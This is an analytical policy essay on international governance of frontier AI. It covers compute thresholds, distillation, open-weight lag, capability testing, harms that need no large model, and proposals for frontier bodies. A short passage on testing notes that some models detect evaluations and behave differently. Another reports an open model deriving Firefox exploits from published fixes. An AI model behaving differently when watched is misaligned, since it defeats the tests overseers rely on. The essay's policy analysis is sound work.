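
In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can take much less compute than training the teacher did. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The ratio may not hold, because BERT was a small model from 2018 that did much simpler tasks.

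Lawmakers could add the teacher's compute to the student's. This works when one company trains both. When the student belongs to another company in another country, an inspector would first have to establish which teacher it learned from. Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, so a company can change what a model will do, sometimes in dangerous ways, with a run that would fall below any threshold.

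Distillation and fine-tuning both start from a model that someone else trained in a large run, so that run still matters. A body that supervises the few large models might influence what other models can learn from them, for example by requiring developers to limit who collects outputs in bulk. But it would be supervising the source of an ability, not every system that has it.

### How long before anyone can download it?

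Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, neither the developer nor its supervisor can take them back. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore gives a rough idea of how long supervising the leading developers can keep an ability contained.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison used an index that combines many tests and included only publicly available models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

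Other measurements give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking skills in October 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level of closed models from six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put two slightly older models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

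A model seven months behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model worked out from the fixes how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The test was controlled, but anyone can download the model.

Kimi and GLM may well have required training runs that an inspector would notice, so detection isn't the main problem. A frontier body could test such a model before its release and ask the developer to hold it back. If the developer refused, or if its government wasn't a member, the body would have given the world three to ten extra months. Software companies could use that time to fix their products, but it is less useful against dangers that take years to prepare for.

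Running a model of a given capability soon stops requiring a data centre. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

### When the line stops doing its job

Over time, developers can reach a given ability with less computing power than a fixed threshold, while more models exceed that threshold because chips get cheaper and more plentiful. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

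*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that developers had trained 23 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's records. The paper's yearly growth rates imply roughly 77 by the end of 2026. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 5 percent chance of more than 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median forecast for the same date is 81. Many of the models would come from the same few companies, so the number of companies should grow more slowly. But a body that examined each model closely would need several times the staff it started with.

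A legal rule often uses a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a proxy can stop serving its purpose, either because lawmakers drafted it carelessly or because the technology changed. The paper counts "frontier AI" as a proxy for models that could seriously threaten public safety. A rule that uses a compute threshold is likely to catch more harmless models each year while also missing a growing number of capable ones.

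The United States faced this problem with supercomputers. In 1991 it restricted their export, defining them as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, then changed it three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then, engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so limits on single machines had little effect. The government kept using this measure of performance until 2006.

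At least one government could change that number whenever it liked, but states that share a treaty have to agree on the change. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but didn't count as being in orbit because it came down before completing a circle. The two countries agreed on a better definition in 1979. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 500,000-fold over those twelve years.

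### Revising the number

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that any number goes out of date, and want it reviewed regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a way to update it. Errors then do less harm, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to go through some tests, and regulators can lower the threshold when they learn that it misses too many dangerous models.

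The EU has given this power to the European Commission, which can amend the threshold without a new law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with California's annual reassessment. The center wants definitions to keep up with the technology so that they cover a relatively small number of exceptional models.

But reviewers can't both keep the list short and cover the dangers. They must raise the compute threshold as compute gets cheaper to keep the list short, but lower it to keep catching models with the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the threshold fell threefold a year, it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years, and the body would be responsible for all 165 models forecast above 10²⁵ FLOP and many more below that. Somebody has to decide which goal matters more, and that decision is political even if it looks technical.

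Within the EU, member states have already delegated that decision. An international body would have to get the same authority from the United States and China. If its members had to agree on each revision to the number, any one of them could block it, much as Russia has reportedly done with export control lists. If the secretariat decided, governments would be agreeing to rules without knowing how much they would cover. Finke describes the same tension in a treaty that caps training. A condition that tracks the real risk is usually harder to verify, and governments would see an expert council with the power to judge it as a loss of sovereignty. The expertise required is fairly modest, since a small team could follow the research on efficiency and recommend a number each year.

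Reviews can also become a formality, and the Institute for Law & AI observes that agencies often treat existing review requirements that way. Its example from chip exports is more encouraging. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fall just within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department banned the modified chips under a rule that took effect in less than a week. This response required a single government with a clear purpose and no partners to consult.

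### Testing what models can do

A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about than a compute threshold is. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 and found wide agreement that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The experts agreed even more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify any threshold, which had the highest average of all 98 statements (1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2). But outsiders can verify compute much more easily than capability.

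To find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, a body needs biologists to write the tests, engineers to get the best performance out of the model, and a secure place to do both. It has to decide how much help is too much. It also needs access to the model, perhaps before release, which China is reluctant to give. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result may be weak evidence. Tests also come after training, so a body that relied on them alone would lose the early warning that made compute attractive as a measure.

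Developers also learn to do well on whatever regulators measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their tests are losing accuracy and reform themselves, rather than treat each failure as a local technical problem to be fixed with a better test. An international body would therefore need the power to change its tests without permission from the developers it tests or their governments.

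The survey suggests that some resistance would come from industry. Participants outside industry tended to favour using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, with an average of 0.79, while private-sector participants tended slightly against it, at −0.17. Private-sector participants were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. Industry made up only about a fifth of the sample, so these averages are rough.

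A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. This reduces the amount of testing but doesn't eliminate it, and it misses capable models that fall below the compute threshold, as a distilled model can.

### Supervising developers

Another option is to supervise the companies that make the leading models instead of sorting the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that an American law for frontier AI target large developers rather than models or uses. It would leave narrow systems, such as software for insurance claims or facial recognition, to other rules.

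A company is a more stable basis for regulation than a training run. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute is a cost, so developers try to use less of it whether or not a law gives them a reason to. Most companies, however, want to grow, and few would shrink to escape a regulator. American banking law already sets different rules for banks depending on how much capital they hold. A supervisor of developers could also look at everything a company does, including inference, distillation and models it uses only internally, without having to decide which training run counts.

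An international body could easily identify the companies at the frontier, because compute spending on the scale of Anthropic's is hard to miss. The list would be short, and drawing it up would take accountants more than machine-learning experts. Supervising the companies would take both. Inspectors would have to understand each company's security, internal experiments and management, and judge whether they are good enough, which requires much more discretion than counting computing operations.

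Governments would notice that a rule about 10²⁶ FLOP applies to whoever reaches it, at least on paper, while a list of large developers in 2026 would consist mostly of well-known American and Chinese companies. A rule based on company size would also miss some developers. A well-funded newcomer may have no revenue, and a group that adapts an open-weight model may have almost no budget. A government laboratory isn't a company, yet it may be the developer that a rival government most wants inspected.

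## Which harms and which countries does the line leave out?

Even if an international body could identify every frontier model without a mistake, it would still miss much of the harm that people do with AI, because much of that harm doesn't involve a frontier model. It would also have little to offer most of its potential members, which have no frontier developers and want other things from AI.

### Harms that need no large training run

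In September 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app called ClothOff to turn ordinary photos of more than 20 girls into fake nudes. The youngest girl was 11. Such an app needs only a modest image generator. Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator from 2022, took about 150,000 chip-hours to train, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, even on faster chips.

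The EU banned "nudification" apps for what they do, regardless of the resources used to train them. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Discriminatory decisions can take even less computing. The Dutch tax authority used a program to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Campaigners at the Bletchley summit called for regulation of the well-established harms from systems of this kind. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement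 Calling for Regulation* lists software that decides who gets social benefits, software that manages workers' pay, and biometric systems in schools and at borders. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* also includes wrongful arrests among the harms AI already causes.

Biology is a harder case, because a specialized model could contribute to the kind of catastrophe that frontier rules exist to prevent. *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (Jernite, 2026), a talk by a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, lists the DNA model Evo 2 as the frontier of its own field. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the earlier rule of thumb, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's.

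In 2025, researchers used Evo models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the roughly 300 they tried produced working viruses. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but the same capability could help someone design a pathogen. Evo 2's developers therefore left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, though no frontier law required them to.

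Proposals for civilian bodies usually leave out armies deliberately, as Trager and colleagues did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them as outside its research focus. Yet armies and civilians increasingly share the same computers. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, which the attackers justified on the grounds that the computing power supported one side's military operations. Banking, payments and transport then failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A civilian inspectorate could have counted the chips in those data centres but would have had no authority over what an army ran on them.

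### The quarrel over the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urges people to reject "frontier AI" altogether.

Part of the dispute is about who chose the term "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, wrote that the British government had let the industry set the agenda, that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Ó hÉigeartaigh, the co-author of the 2020 defence of specialized forums, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper with a few authors from OpenAI and most from elsewhere, though he understood that people had used the term earlier. The exchange appears on the blog Making Science Public (2023). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their industry group, the Frontier Model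 Forum, have all adopted the term, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

Other critics object to the frontier metaphor. In Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Sanders and Schneier argue that technology companies use the image of the frontiersman to present themselves as accountable to no one. *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, links the metaphor to colonial expansion. These complaints matter for public debate but not much for the design of a treaty. The EU's label, "systemic risk", avoids the metaphor and covers roughly the same models.

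Jernite's more substantial point is that talk of a single frontier implies that bigger is better and that AI will be centralized. Developers also compete to build models that are cheaper to train, more transparent, smaller or faster. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits when people take those other contests seriously, but a regulator that looks only at the largest models could indeed miss developments elsewhere.

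Advocates of a frontier body favor a focus on catastrophe partly because governments disagree about it less than about privacy or speech. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) treats this relative agreement as a reason for suspicion. It argues that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral because nobody opposes survival, but that it directs attention to imagined catastrophes. It also argues that people start by assuming AGI might one day exist and end by treating it as a fixed premise of policy, even though governments could choose to promote or avoid it.

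The word "imaginary" has become hard to defend. By late 2026, anyone could download a model that could work out attacks on Firefox. In October 2023, a UK government paper had already found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, though it noted that many experts thought this highly unlikely. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, as long as people stick to futures they can understand reasonably well from what they know now.

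But the charge that developers defined the problem can hold even if the risks are real. A company can be right about a danger and still benefit when officials spend their time on that danger instead of on the products it already sells. Officials have done this to varying degrees. A California State Assembly hearing considered both automated decisions and frontier models, including how lawmakers should weigh common, concrete harms against remote but possibly catastrophic ones. The EU has legislated on both. International summits have much less time than a parliament, so the subject they choose probably displaces others. People who work on catastrophic risk concede part of the point. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the term "frontier AI" for some purposes but warns that governance should not stop at those models.

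### Which harms can a country handle alone?

Defenders of a narrow body can reasonably reply to most of this that international agreements are slow and hard to get, so states should save them for problems no state can solve alone. Stauffacher compares AI to banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra capital requirements and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left the rest of banking to national regulators. For AI, he would limit binding international rules to extreme cross-border risks, namely loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would decide everything else for themselves, with some voluntary technical cooperation.

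The Dutch benefits affair fits this reply well. Dutch officials caused the harm, Dutch institutions investigated it, and the Dutch parliament could change the rules without asking any other country, so an international AI inspectorate would have added very little.

Almendralejo fits it only in part. The children who made the pictures lived in Spain, and a Spanish youth court put 15 of them on probation in 2024. But The Guardian linked the app, ClothOff, to people in Belarus, and as long as they stayed there, Spain could only punish the users and try to block the site. The EU ban gives regulators a stronger legal basis for shutting such apps out of a market of 27 countries, but it doesn't give them police powers in Belarus. Girls in countries with small markets and no such law have even less protection.

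National action works better against a large company with a business to lose. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of the frontier developer xAI, after users had it undress women and children in photos. The case also shows a second gap in the frontier line, which can cover a model without covering the harm it does. California's law would cover a developer of xAI's size, but fake nudes fall far short of the mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that the law counts as catastrophic.

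Sexual deepfakes therefore need international cooperation, contrary to the simple version of the reply, but of a different kind from what a frontier body would provide. Police have to share evidence, and app stores, payment companies and web hosts have to cut off sellers wherever they are. Broad participation matters a great deal because sellers can move to any country that stays out. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on training runs would do nothing to stop them. Criminal law is probably a better way to address the problem. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 already includes a provision for outlawing the sharing of intimate images without consent, although it targets people who spread the images rather than people who sell the tools.

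### 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
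|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The narrowing to frontier AI did not cause most countries' exclusion, because small groups of mostly rich countries were writing the rules before anyone spoke of frontier AI. Of the seven initiatives, only the Bletchley Declaration and its successor, the Seoul declaration of 2024, came out of the frontier AI summits. The OECD and G20 principles of 2019 and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention concerned AI in general, and most of the world was missing from those too.

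The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measures only exclusion from limited-membership groups. It is also out of date. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres said that 111 of the countries that came had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

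A frontier body would offer these countries some protection from disasters that start elsewhere. That protection is worth having, but they would get it whether or not they joined, because stopping someone from making a pathogen protects non-members too. Few of them have a frontier developer to supervise or would have much influence over the states that do. Stauffacher thinks the pressing question for most states is how to get access to the technology at all. A civil society coalition also put development first. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, calls for AI governance led by the Global South and built on development, human rights and environmental limits.

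Even the definition of a catastrophe can work against a small state. Barbados's economy produces about $7 billion a year, so an attack on its banks that cost $500 million would be a national disaster, but it would still fall short of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. California wrote that law for itself, but an international body that copied the figure would exclude some national disasters in its smaller member states.

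### Computing power beside safety

Barbados and the UN co-hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026). Military uses were off the agenda and there were no plans to negotiate a text, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026), published before the summit.

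At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things themselves. He wanted states to develop it within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation.

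The participants' requests covered both frontier AI and development. They urged support for an initiative, started by Norway and Finland, to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic amount of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing Call to Action included a request for more investment in the Global South. Finland's transport ministry also came away with both concerns, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026).

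Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that a country that can't afford to understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its own people. This is the best reason for treating the omitted harms and the omitted countries as one subject. Gill cited figures that support her argument. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, and low-income countries have six. If a frontier body found a dangerous flaw and warned its members, a country without such a team would have trouble acting on the warning.

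Testing has the same problem. allAfrica (2026) cites a UN scientific panel as saying that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. An inspectorate that tested mainly in English and Chinese could pass a model that gives dangerous answers in Bajan. Barbadians with some chips and training would be best placed to notice.

Mottley also wanted powers unrelated to computing. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. The switch would have to be a condition of sale. It could work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it would not work for an open-weight copy on a private machine. A small country may also be unable to insist on the condition unless larger buyers do too.

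The pools would provide only a basic level of computing, far less than the 14,300 recent chips that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy for 90 days. Stauffacher doesn't think this matters much, because adapting an existing open model to local languages, laws and farming brings most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. He is probably right about the benefit, but a country that adapts other people's models still depends on the developers to keep publishing them.

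### The nuclear bargain

The idea of exchanging access for restraint comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge if they can. Stauffacher wants an AI agreement with the same structure, in which states accept rules on extreme risks in exchange for computing power and open models. Without such an exchange, he argues, most nations will see rules on frontier AI as the leading countries "pulling up the ladder behind them".

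He also treats the treaty as a warning. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never delivered enough of what Article IV promised, so he wants access to AI to be real, funded and early. Bridgetown produced appeals for money and computing power, which is roughly the kind of unfunded commitment he warns about.

India's 1974 nuclear test is a second warning from the nuclear record. India, which had not joined the treaty, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing dual-use technology always carries this risk, and open models carry more of it than reactors do, because Canada could at least stop helping with India's nuclear programme, but nobody can withdraw a model from people who have downloaded it. An access programme could limit the danger by sharing only models that testers consider safe enough, but then somebody has to decide which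 models poor countries may have, and decisions of that kind caused much of the resentment in the nuclear case.

The analogy with the nuclear treaty is weakest on what poorer countries would give in return. Under that treaty, they gave up the option of building a bomb. Most of them have no prospect of building a frontier model soon, so they would give up little by promising not to build an unsafe one, and Washington and Beijing would gain little from the promise. Some have more to offer. Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies might use, while Barbados can offer mainly its vote and its public support. Any scheme that punishes holdouts through trade would also need many countries to enforce it.

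Stauffacher's claim that no binding regime will appear without access is therefore too strong. The United States and China could bind themselves without other countries' consent, and that would provide most of the protection. The claim is much more plausible for an agreement negotiated through the UN, where the 118 countries are a majority, or for one meant to restrain future developers as well as current ones.

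### Would a better line help?

Redrawing the line would help most with biology. Evo 2 would have exceeded the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, 10²³ operations, about twentyfold. The Bletchley Declaration covered some narrow AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts specialized models as frontier AI if they lead their field, with no compute threshold. Leaving them out is therefore a flaw in where particular proposals draw the line, especially those like Stauffacher's, which names biological misuse as a reason for binding rules but sets the threshold at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules could deal with narrow tools, since their makers can foresee the danger. Evo 2's makers did foresee it, but the precaution they took was voluntary. The drawback of including such tools is that the body would have to deal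 with many universities and small institutes as well as a handful of rich companies.

No change to a threshold would bring in the Dutch tax office or ClothOff. A body that covered them would have to oversee thousands of small developers and a great many ordinary offices, which would make it a body for all AI. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, would like to broaden "AI safety" to include discrimination, surveillance and other social harms. That seems right as a description of what governments should care about, but giving one inspectorate so broad a mandate would bring back every difficulty that the narrowing was meant to remove. Any narrow mandate has the drawback of omitting these harms, and how serious that is depends on whether other institutions address them.

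Governments would exclude the military from a body for all AI, too, because they don't want outsiders inspecting their armies. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention cover far more than frontier models, and both leave out national defence. The exclusion is more awkward for a frontier body, though, because Guterres observed that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, nearly the same ones the body would supervise. An inspector could examine a company's commercial model and never learn that the company had trained a more capable one for the army.

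The objection that the frontier line leaves out some countries is partly right. Any body for frontier risks will be more relevant to the United States than to Barbados, and an organization for all AI, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025, can more naturally offer access and training. But with donors, a frontier body could also provide chip pools, local testing and money for incident teams. It could also measure damage against the size of the victim's economy instead of in billions of dollars, which would only require different wording in the treaty.

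## Is a body for frontier AI alone still centralization?

If states created a body for frontier AI alone, other institutions would still handle hiring software, welfare fraud detection, fake nudes and military AI, as advocates of such a body intend. But several of the benefits that Cihon and colleagues expected in 2020 from a central body depended on its breadth, so a narrow body would not necessarily provide them.

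### What survives the narrowing

A body for all AI could spare small countries more meetings than a frontier body could. Suppose a country sends delegates to ten international forums on AI, three of which deal with frontier models. A body for all AI could replace all ten. A frontier body could replace three, which would leave the country with eight forums, counting the new body, or eleven if governments kept the three old ones open. Many forums already exist. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists work by the G7, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the Council of Europe, national safety institutes, UN and British expert groups, and standards organizations. Under a frontier body, talks on autonomous weapons would also continue separately. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a group of government experts has led those talks since 2017 under the Convention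 on Certain Conventional Weapons.

A body for frontier AI alone could make rules consistent only within its own field. It could replace the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶ with a single one, and give developers one set of tests and one form for reporting incidents. But it couldn't settle disputes with institutions outside that field. For example, a hospital might buy a medical assistant built on a frontier model. The frontier body, worried about pathogens, might make the developer block detailed questions about viruses, while the World Health Organization, which has begun to develop standards for AI in health, might want doctors to get full answers. Neither organization would outrank the other, so the hospital would face the kind of contradiction that a central body was supposed to prevent.

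The example also shows that a frontier body could affect other fields without authority over them. In 2020, a body for one part of AI looked weak unless other uses of AI depended on that part. Many uses now depend on frontier models, because companies build products for hospitals, banks and offices on a few general-purpose models. A rule for those models would affect all these customers, and health or banking regulators might have to adapt to it. The body could therefore have considerable power despite its narrow mandate, but no duty to balance one field against another.

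Some drawbacks of centralization also shrink when the body covers only frontier AI. Cihon and colleagues worried that if a central body handled many issues, its failure would damage work on all of them. If a frontier inspectorate failed, the talks on weapons and the rules on privacy would continue.

Their definition of centralization sets no minimum breadth, so a frontier body would centralize the governance of frontier AI while leaving AI governance as a whole fragmented. But whether it would centralize even frontier governance depends on how many jobs it gets, and most of the people who narrowed the object to frontier AI did not want one institution to do everything. Ho and colleagues described four institutions. Belfield also described four: the agency, the chip agreement, national regulation, and an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI.

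### The Carnegie case for several institutions

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick explained in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper why AI would probably end up with a regime complex. They thought AI needed institutions for at least four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. These jobs call for different members. Almost every country should have a say in sharing benefits, while a few countries with the relevant technology may be able to agree on security measures much faster. Separate institutions can also start with voluntary commitments while governments argue about treaties.

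Klein and Patrick objected to an IAEA for AI partly because AI is a broad suite of technologies that spreads easily, apart from the most advanced chips, whereas a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and a large programme that is hard to hide. Narrowing the object to frontier AI weakens this objection, because a frontier training run is much closer to the nuclear case than AI in general is. Their other objections still apply. Private companies lead the development of AI and have little profit incentive to slow down, and the United States and China have no equivalent of the mutual nuclear threat that pushed Washington and Moscow towards arms control.

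The four jobs remain even when a body covers only frontier AI, and some of them fit badly in one organization. The IPCC doesn't recommend policies, which helps governments with opposing policies accept its findings. An inspectorate has to say who broke the rules. If the same organization did both the scientific assessments and the inspections, a government accused of cheating would have a reason to attack the science too.

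Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex has serious drawbacks. Nobody coordinates it, so institutions can duplicate work or leave gaps, and rival powers can set up competing bodies when they dislike the existing ones. To limit these problems, they want countries to negotiate shared principles early. That is a fairly weak remedy because, as they point out, governments already endorse nearly identical lists of principles while writing very different laws.

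### Which problems need other countries at all?

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, took a different approach. They didn't begin with a kind of AI or a design for an institution. They compared nine areas of policy and asked how much states would gain from handling each one internationally, using four factors:

- **Cross-border externalities.** People in one country suffer from what a developer or user does in another.
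- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies can escape strict rules by moving their work to a country with lax ones.
- **Uneven governance capacity.** Some governments lack the staff or money to do the job alone.
- **Interoperability.** Incompatible national rules make companies repeat work or keep products out of some markets.

Testing models for dangerous abilities does well on all four. A model released in one country can help a criminal in another, and a developer could choose to release it where nobody requires tests. Few governments employ people who can run the tests, and a shared method would save each country from repeating the work. Bias is different because a hiring program mostly harms applicants where an employer uses it, and countries disagree about what fair treatment requires.

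The table sets the group's results beside the likely mandate of a frontier body.

| Policy area | Benefit of international handling | Would a frontier body cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that provide computing power | Strong | Yes, for large training runs |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Yes, for the leading models |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Yes, for the leading developers |
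| Incident monitoring | Strong | Only when a frontier model is involved |
| Content provenance (showing where an image or text came from) | Strong | Mostly no, since small models make convincing fakes |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | Perhaps |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | No |
| Data provenance (showing where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Mostly no |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | No |

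A body for frontier AI would take on most of the work that gains most from cooperation, and would leave privacy and bias to governments, which can largely handle them alone. This is a better reason to limit the body to frontier AI than the claim that frontier risks are more important. But content provenance also needs cooperation, and it falls mostly outside frontier AI. The weaker result for chip distribution fits poorly with plans like Belfield's that rely on an international chip agreement.

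A strong case for cooperation is also not a case for a central body, because five areas could have five institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches problems to separate models: the IAEA's nuclear incident scale for classifying risks, international standards bodies for authenticating content, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for police cooperation. Cooperation also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same four factors and warns that coordination constrains sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can take a very long time to negotiate.

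### Could a few governments manage without a body?

A body for frontier AI is practical if only a few companies in two or three countries matter. But those countries could then regulate the companies themselves, or sign a treaty with each other, and would not need a new organization.

National law is the simplest option, and a good American law and a good Chinese law would together cover nearly all frontier developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggests that countries that only use frontier models can regulate the businesses that deploy AI if they keep those markets competitive. They will struggle to regulate the companies that make the models, which know far more about the models than regulators do and compete with them for the same experts. Companies can also evade national rules. *AI regulation*, a study of regulatory arbitrage, describes how companies respond to regulation by adapting or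 moving activities elsewhere, after which the government either tolerates the evasion or tries to apply its rules abroad. A frontier developer can't quickly move a data centre, but it can rent one abroad, as Chinese developers have done.

A treaty between the United States and China would go further, and the two countries could inspect each other, as the parties to START did. Either country could veto the treaty, just as either could veto a larger body, but fewer parties would be involved.

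A club is somewhere in between. The Carnegie Endowment paper points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It rates countries' laws, and banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist, so it is quite powerful even though it is informal. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar club for AI could rate how well countries supervise frontier developers. It would have less leverage, though, because customers who dislike its rules can download a Chinese model, whereas banks everywhere needed access to the founders' financial markets. Klein and Patrick also warn that groups such as the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia and India, could found a rival club.

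### Ball's private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) rejects a central regulator for frontier AI, even at the national level. He thinks frontier AI is the right focus for now because dangerous new abilities usually appear there first and only a few companies are involved, but he argues that a single government regulator would become a chokepoint. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, could all lobby it to slow AI down, even though it would regulate only a few AI companies.

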